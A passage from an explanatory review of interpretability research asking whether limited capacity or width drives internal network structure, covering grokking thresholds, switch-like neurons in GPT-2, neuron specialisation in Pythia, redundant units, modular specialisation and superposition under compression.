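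Some structures can form without correlated inputs or scarce dimensions. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to give the direction from one of the 1,000 largest American cities to another. Each pair appeared only once, so no pair of cities was correlated. The network's vectors still contained a map, and a linear readout recovered the coordinates of cities it had not been fitted on with an R² of 0.98. Keeping only the vector directions that encode the map lowered accuracy from 97.9% to 93.2%, and removing them lowered it to 22.4%.

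The map reflects what the network has to compute. It should remain if the network's width or how often cities appear together changes, but it might disappear if the task did not depend on location.

### Whether capacity determines when a network groks

Researchers can apply the same kind of test to the order in which a network learns. A network groks if it first memorises its training examples and only later generalises to unseen ones. Song and Ye tested the hypothesis that grokking begins once a network has enough capacity to memorise its training set.

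They trained small transformers to divide whole numbers modulo a prime p, using half of the p(p − 1) possible problems for training. Memorising that many random answers takes

K = ½ · p(p − 1) · log₂(p + 2) bits

because the vocabulary has p + 2 symbols. At the 0.785 bits per parameter that Song and Ye measured, the hypothesis predicts that grokking begins at

P_mem = K / 0.785 parameters.

The networks had two layers and stream widths from 10 to 1,000. In the main experiment, Song and Ye trained ten networks with different seeds for each combination of width and prime. They counted a network size as grokking consistently if all ten runs reached 99% training accuracy before reaching 98% accuracy on unseen problems.

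For p = 107, K is about 38,400 bits and P_mem is about 49,000 parameters. A network of width 62 has about 137,000 parameters, 2.8 times as many as the hypothesis requires, but at least one of the ten runs generalised without delay. At width 64, all ten memorised first. A network can therefore have more than enough capacity to memorise and still generalise without delay.

Song and Ye proposed that whether a network memorises or generalises first depends on which process is faster. They defined T_mem as the number of epochs a network needs to memorise random data with the same information content as the training set, and T_gen as the number it needs to reach 99% accuracy on unseen division problems. Grokking should begin at the network size where T_mem falls below T_gen.

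Across ten primes from 97 to 139, this crossing had a rank correlation of 0.988 with the size at which consistent grokking began. This correlation alone is weak evidence against the capacity hypothesis, because P_mem also grows with p. Adding the crossing to a prediction based on P_mem significantly improved the fit, which is stronger evidence, though the comparison has only ten data points. The account is also incomplete, because grokking typically began at a size 32% below the crossing.

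Capacity still matters because it affects how fast a network memorises. Measurements from different primes and sizes fell roughly on one curve when Song and Ye plotted memorisation time against the load f = K/(0.785·P), where P is the number of parameters:

T_mem ≈ 12.07 · e^(11.1·f)

At a load of 0.4, doubling the number of parameters halves the load to 0.2 and cuts the memorisation time from about 1,000 epochs to 110. Generalisation also gets faster as networks grow, but much more gradually.

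To predict what happens at larger primes, Song and Ye fitted both times over a narrower range of loads:

T_gen ≈ 8.02 × 10⁸ · p^(−0.452) · P^(−1.11)

T_mem ≈ 2.94 · e^(15.5·f)

In very large networks, the second formula approaches a minimum of 2.94 epochs, while the first keeps falling. Memorisation is therefore faster only over a middle range of sizes. Solving the two equations gives these approximate limits in parameters:

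| Prime p | Enough room to memorise | Memorisation becomes faster | Generalisation becomes faster again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97 | 39,000 | 150,000 | 5.6 million |
| 113 | 55,000 | 240,000 | 5.0 million |
| 139 | 87,000 | 530,000 | 3.9 million |
| 173 | 141,000 | Never | – |

The range shrinks as p grows and disappears at p ≈ 167.89, with a 95% interval from 148.84 to 193.38. Above that value, the formulas predict that no network will grok consistently, however large it is. This prediction relies on extrapolation, because Song and Ye measured memorisation times only up to a width of 256, or about 2 million parameters.

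They then tested larger primes. None of the sizes they tried grokked consistently at 193, 197 or 199, although five did at 173, 181 and 191, which are above the predicted limit but within its interval. Individual runs could still grok at larger primes. At p = 199, 30 of 190 runs memorised first, including seven of the ten at width 364. With only the first five seeds, that width would have counted as grokking consistently, so the apparent limit depends partly on the number of seeds.

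The crossing and grokking remained linked under changes to the learning rate, weight decay and share of problems used for training, but the gap between them varied. The experiments on the scale of the initial weights were inconclusive because Song and Ye could locate both the crossing and the start of grokking in only five cases.

The way they scored accuracy also weakens the case against the capacity hypothesis. They measured training accuracy with dropout, which randomly switches off some units, but measured accuracy on unseen problems without it. When they scored the random-data runs without dropout, memorisation appeared 2 to 14 times faster, with the largest differences in narrow networks. Some narrow networks that seemed to generalise at once may therefore have memorised their training problems first. Scoring both accuracies without dropout would show how many networks above P_mem generalise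 without memorising first.

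## How internal structure changes when width changes

A width sweep can show how a network's structure changes with width, as well as how its loss changes. The only evidence so far on how width affects the switch-like neurons in GPT-2 Small comes from the larger released versions of GPT-2, and it is weaker than it first appears.

### On-off neurons in GPT-2

A preprint by Balogh studied the last MLP of GPT-2 Small (layer 11, counting from 0) on 500,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. Balogh fitted the best linear approximation to the MLP and used the size of the remainder to measure how much nonlinear processing each token received. Balogh counted a neuron as on if its output was above 0.1.

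Seven neurons were each on for 75–99% of the most linear quarter of tokens, but for only 16–26% of the most nonlinear 5%. Neuron 2,123 showed the opposite pattern and was on for 0.4% of the first group and 80.7% of the second. This exception neuron was on for 94.7% of tokens when none of the seven was on, and for 0.5% when all seven were.

That is a range of 94 percentage points. Balogh also tried 1,000 random groups of neurons with roughly similar firing rates, and the largest range was 53.5 points. An untrained GPT-2 showed no such pattern, so training must have produced it. The pattern also predicts when the MLP matters, since removing the MLP's output raised perplexity by 43.3% on tokens where none of the seven neurons was on and by 10.1% where all of them were. The exception neuron is only an indicator, because switching it off alone changed perplexity by less than 0.1%.

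It is less clear that these neurons are simply on or off. Raising the firing threshold from 0.1 to 1.0 lowers the average firing rate of the seven from 74.5% to 23.4%, so their output is between 0.1 and 1.0 about half the time. Balogh reports that on-off values predict which quarter of tokens is most nonlinear as well as graded values do (79.2% and 78.8% accuracy), but always answering "no" would be right 75% of the time. Graded values were clearly better at predicting the size of the MLP's output.

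*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026), a follow-up on the same layer, reports different firing rates for the exception neuron. The neuron is "on" for 70.9% of tokens at a threshold of 0.1 and 11.3% at a threshold of 1.0, compared with 11.3% and 6.2% in the first paper. The follow-up also counts sufficiently negative outputs as "on" at the lower threshold, which may explain part of the difference at 0.1 but not the difference at 1.0.

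### Why the larger GPT-2 models cannot settle the cause

Balogh's null hypothesis is that the pattern arises because 3,072 neurons are too few for smoother processing, so it should fade as capacity grows. The results from GPT-2 Medium and Large seem to fit this. In Medium, neuron 2,123 fired for about 2% of tokens regardless of how many of the other seven were on. In Large, it fired slightly more often when more of the seven were on, the reverse of the pattern in Small.

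However, Balogh tested the neurons with the same numbers as those in Small. Neurons in a layer are numbered arbitrarily, since reordering them together with their weights leaves the network's function unchanged, so neuron 2,123 in Medium has no special connection with neuron 2,123 in Small. Balogh acknowledges this and leaves the search for each model's own exception neuron to future work. In Medium he also looked at layer 11, in the middle of that model. *Darkness Visible* predicts that deeper models will have the pattern in their last layer, but this is untested.

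Even a proper search might not identify the cause, because the three models differ in several ways at once:

| Model | Layers | Stream width | Neurons per MLP | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 12 | 768 | 3,072 | 124 million |
| GPT-2 Medium | 24 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 345 million |
| GPT-2 Large | 36 | 1,280 | 5,120 | 774 million |

From Small to Large, the number of layers triples while the width grows by only two thirds. If the pattern faded, the cause could be the wider MLPs, the wider residual stream, the lower loss that larger models reach, or the additional layers, which may leave less for the last layer to correct. With one training run per size, chance differences between runs could also look like an effect of size.

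Comparing layers within GPT-2 Small avoids some of these problems, because all 12 MLPs have the same width and were trained together on the same text. The first paper found looser versions of the pattern in some other layers, mostly late ones, while the follow-up found tightly coordinated firing only in layer 11, the last layer. Width alone cannot explain this difference between layers. Attributing it to capacity would require evidence that layer 11 has more to compute than the others. The nonlinear part of its output is about four times as large as in layer 0, but a larger output does not necessarily require more capacity.

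The follow-up also found that the exception neuron belongs to a group of five that usually fire together. In the most similar pair, both neurons fired on 99.8% of the tokens on which either did. The group's lowest overlap, 91%, is unremarkable, because two independent neurons that each fire 95% of the time would overlap by about 90%. The 99.8% overlap is evidence against a shortage of neurons, since a layer that was severely short of them would be unlikely to use two for almost the same on-off signal. The evidence is modest because the two may differ in how strongly they fire or in what they contribute to the output.

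### The reduced-width test

Balogh proposes training narrower versions of GPT-2 to see whether the pattern strengthens, and constraining larger models, for example by pruning them, to see whether it returns.

Experimenters could train one series of networks with 12 layers, a 768-entry residual stream, and 768, 1,536, 3,072 or 6,144 neurons per MLP. A second series would keep 3,072 neurons per MLP and vary the width of the residual stream. Both series need the usual controls for a width sweep.

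Researchers have to find the exception neuron separately in each network. A wider layer has more candidates, so its best match will tend to look better by chance. Choosing the neurons on one half of the text and measuring the pattern on the other half would remove most of this bias. Measuring random groups of neurons, like those in the original study, would show how strong a pattern to expect by chance at each width.

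If the pattern weakens as the MLPs widen, in every seed and at matched loss, the likely cause is a shortage of neurons. If it weakens only when the stream widens, the result supports Balogh's own explanation, that the stream is crowded because it has too few dimensions. If the pattern stays the same in both series, neither shortage explains it.

The pruning test is harder to interpret because a rule that keeps the neurons with the largest outputs might select switch-like neurons that the larger model already had. Experimenters should therefore record how switch-like the surviving neurons were before pruning and try several pruning rules.

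### Dedicated and split neurons in Pythia

In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues examined many more features in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. They trained simple classifiers to detect a feature of the text from the activations of only a few neurons, in Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. If one neuron is enough to detect the feature, the model may have a neuron dedicated to it.

On average, features needed fewer neurons in larger models, but the effect varied by feature. As the models grew, some features gained a dedicated neuron, others split into more specific features with their own neurons, and some hardly changed.

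The first pattern is what we would expect if the narrower model were short of neurons, because a wider layer doesn't have to share neurons between as many features. Splitting is more ambiguous. If a neuron for French text is replaced by separate neurons for French news and French fiction, the smaller model may have had no spare neuron, or it may not have learned the distinction. Features that stay the same are evidence against the idea that a shortage of neurons determines how every feature is represented.

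All Pythia models were trained on the same text, which makes the comparison cleaner than one between unrelated models. But from the smallest to the largest of these models, the residual stream widens from 512 to 4,096 entries and the number of layers grows from 6 to 32, so the comparison can't separate the effect of width from that of depth. Larger models also have more neurons, which makes it easier to find one that happens to track a feature well. The results are therefore compatible with a capacity-based explanation for some features, but don't establish one.

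### Redundant and removable units in wide networks

In *Frivolous Units*, Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019) varied the width of image classifiers by multiplying the number of units or filters by factors from 1/4 to 4, keeping the rest of the architecture the same. They used the combination of learning rate and batch size that gave the highest accuracy. Wider networks were at least as accurate as narrower ones.

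A network could do without two kinds of unit. Prunable units can be removed without much change to the network's outputs. Redundant units have activations that are weighted sums of other units' activations, so a smaller network could compute the same function with adjusted weights.

A unit can be redundant without being prunable. Suppose a unit passes its activation u to the output through a weight of 1. A wider network could have two copies of this unit, with outgoing weights of 10.5 and −9.5. The output is still 10.5u − 9.5u = u, but removing one copy changes it to either 10.5u or −9.5u. An experimenter who only removed units would conclude that both were essential.

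In ResNet18 and Inception-v3, two standard image classifiers, redundancy grew about as fast as the networks, while the number of prunable units grew much faster. Much of the extra width therefore went into units that the trained networks did not need.

Casper and colleagues trained AlexNet, an older image classifier, on CIFAR-10 using two standard methods of choosing the initial weights. With small initial weights, wider networks became much more tolerant of having units removed, while correlations between units rose only slightly. With larger initial weights, correlations rose strongly and tolerance rose much less. Accuracy did not drop in either case. Spare capacity makes both removable and correlated units possible, but the initial weights influence which kind a network develops, so that part of the structure is driven by optimisation.

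This matters for the GPT-2 comparison because a wider model may contain several copies of the same switch. Balogh reports that the top neurons in layer 11 of GPT-2 Large had activations correlated above 0.98. A search for a single exception neuron could miss a signal shared by many near-copies and wrongly suggest that the pattern had disappeared.

### Modules that specialise when resources are scarce

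The clearest case of limited resources producing internal structure comes from very small networks. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) connected two modules, each a small recurrent network that processes its input over several time steps. The combined network received two handwritten digits and had to report one of them. Which one depended on whether the digits were both odd or both even, or one of each. If each module recognises one digit, it needs to send the other module only one bit, indicating whether its digit is odd or even.

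Specialisation was measured by freezing the trained network and training a separate classifier to read each digit from each module. The classifiers' accuracy was rescaled so that chance was 0 and perfect accuracy was 1. For example, if the first digit can be read from a module with 91% accuracy and the second with 28%, and chance is 10%, the rescaled scores are 0.9 and 0.2. The difference, 0.7, is the module's specialisation. If the other module has the same difference in favour of the second digit, the network's score is also 0.7.

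They varied the number of neurons per module, the number of connections between modules, and how often the two digits were the same. They repeated the experiment with three arrangements of inputs and outputs.

When each module received only its own digit, specialisation depended mainly on the number of connections. With 25 neurons per module, specialisation was weak even when only about 70 of the 625 possible connections in each direction were present. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, had found much the same with 100 neurons per module. On two of their three measures, specialisation began to rise only when fewer than about 1% of the possible connections were present.

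When both modules received both digits, the number of neurons had the most influence on specialisation. Modules specialised when they became too small for a single module to recognise both digits. This is good evidence that capacity, counted in neurons, drives the structure, because the task and arrangement stayed the same while module size changed. However, the effect was weaker than in networks with separate inputs.

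Specialisation required more than scarcity, and it disappeared when the two digits were often the same. Recognising one digit then reveals much about the other, so dividing the work helps less. The score may exaggerate this effect, because a classifier that recognises the first digit can often predict the second.

Specialisation also depended on the design of the output. When the modules had separate outputs and the more confident one determined the answer, one module often became dominant and learned to recognise both digits. The modules specialised more when they shared an output. Networks with the same number of neurons can therefore differ in how specialised their modules become.

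Specialisation changed while a network processed a single pair of images, although its weights stayed the same. In networks with many connections, it fell as soon as the modules began to communicate. Comparisons between sizes should therefore measure every network at the same processing step. They should also account for performance, because accuracy rose with the number of connections.

### Squeezed networks that do not enter superposition

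A network with too few dimensions does not always overlap its features. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) compressed the residual streams of transformers that reverse or sort short sequences into fewer dimensions. Some of these transformers came from Tracr, a tool that converts a written program into transformer weights, and others had learned the tasks through ordinary training.

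To count features, they trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations and calculated each feature's share pᵢ of the total activation. The effective number of features is

F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Four features with equal shares of the activation give F = 4. If one has 70% and the others have 10% each, F is about 2.6. A ratio of F to the number of dimensions above 1 means the network represents more effective features than it has dimensions, which Bereska and colleagues treat as superposition.

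The compiled reversal network began with 45 dimensions but used only about 12 effective features, and the sorting network used about 10. As the residual stream narrowed towards these numbers, the ratio of effective features to dimensions rose from about 0.3 to 1, where it stayed. Below that width, the number of features fell along with the number of dimensions, and performance declined and eventually collapsed.

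The shortage of dimensions hurt performance in these networks but did not produce superposition. Bereska and colleagues suggest this is because the features are not sparse, since reversing or sorting a sequence uses most of them on most inputs. That agrees with the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, where overlap helps only if features are rarely active together. Bereska and colleagues describe the finding as preliminary, and the experiment did not vary sparsity. A direct test would be to leave most positions in each sequence blank and check whether the ratio rises above 1.

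The squeezing method may also have prevented some solutions, because its loss gave much more weight to reproducing the original network's internal vectors than to matching its outputs. A narrow network trained from scratch without this constraint might end up with a different arrangement.

Other experiments by Bereska and colleagues show that width can reverse the effect of adversarial training, in which a network learns from inputs altered to make it fail. On handwritten digits, adversarial training reduced the number of effective features in networks with 8 hidden units but increased it in networks with 512, compared with ordinarily trained networks of the same width. The internal structure therefore depended on the training method as well as on width.

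### Cleaner structure under an imposed constraint

Researchers can also limit a network's capacity to make it easier to understand. In 2025, OpenAI researchers trained transformers in which most weights had to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They then took a simple task, such as closing a quotation with the right kind of mark, and removed every part of the network that the task did not need, leaving what is called a circuit.

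The circuits in these weight-sparse transformers were roughly one sixteenth the size of those in ordinary transformers with a similar loss on ordinary text. Making a model sparser without changing its size shrank its circuits but raised its loss. Larger sparse models offered a better trade-off between circuit size and loss.

Enlarging a model while limiting its non-zero weights gives it more dimensions without a matching increase in usable parameters. The cleaner circuits that result are consistent with the idea that a shortage of dimensions contributes to the tangled circuits in ordinary models. But limiting the weights also changes which solutions training can reach, so the cleaner circuits do not establish why the ordinary ones are tangled.

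In the earlier example of a layer with two neurons and two features, mapping the features to the neurons takes two non-zero weights if each neuron represents one feature, and four in the rotated arrangement, where both neurons are polysemantic. A limit of two non-zero weights therefore makes each neuron represent one feature, even though a shortage of dimensions did not cause the polysemanticity.

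Béna and Goodman show that a shortage of neurons or connections can make modules specialise. But specialised parts in a large network may have another cause, such as separate inputs or a shared output.

One way to investigate why circuits become tangled would be to take a trained weight-sparse transformer, remove the limit on nonzero weights and continue training on the same text. This adds usable parameters without changing the width. If the circuits became tangled while the loss stayed the same, limited capacity would not have forced the tangling. If the loss fell as they became tangled, the denser arrangement might be a better use of limited dimensions. Repeating the experiment on a wider copy would then show whether extra dimensions reduce the tangling.
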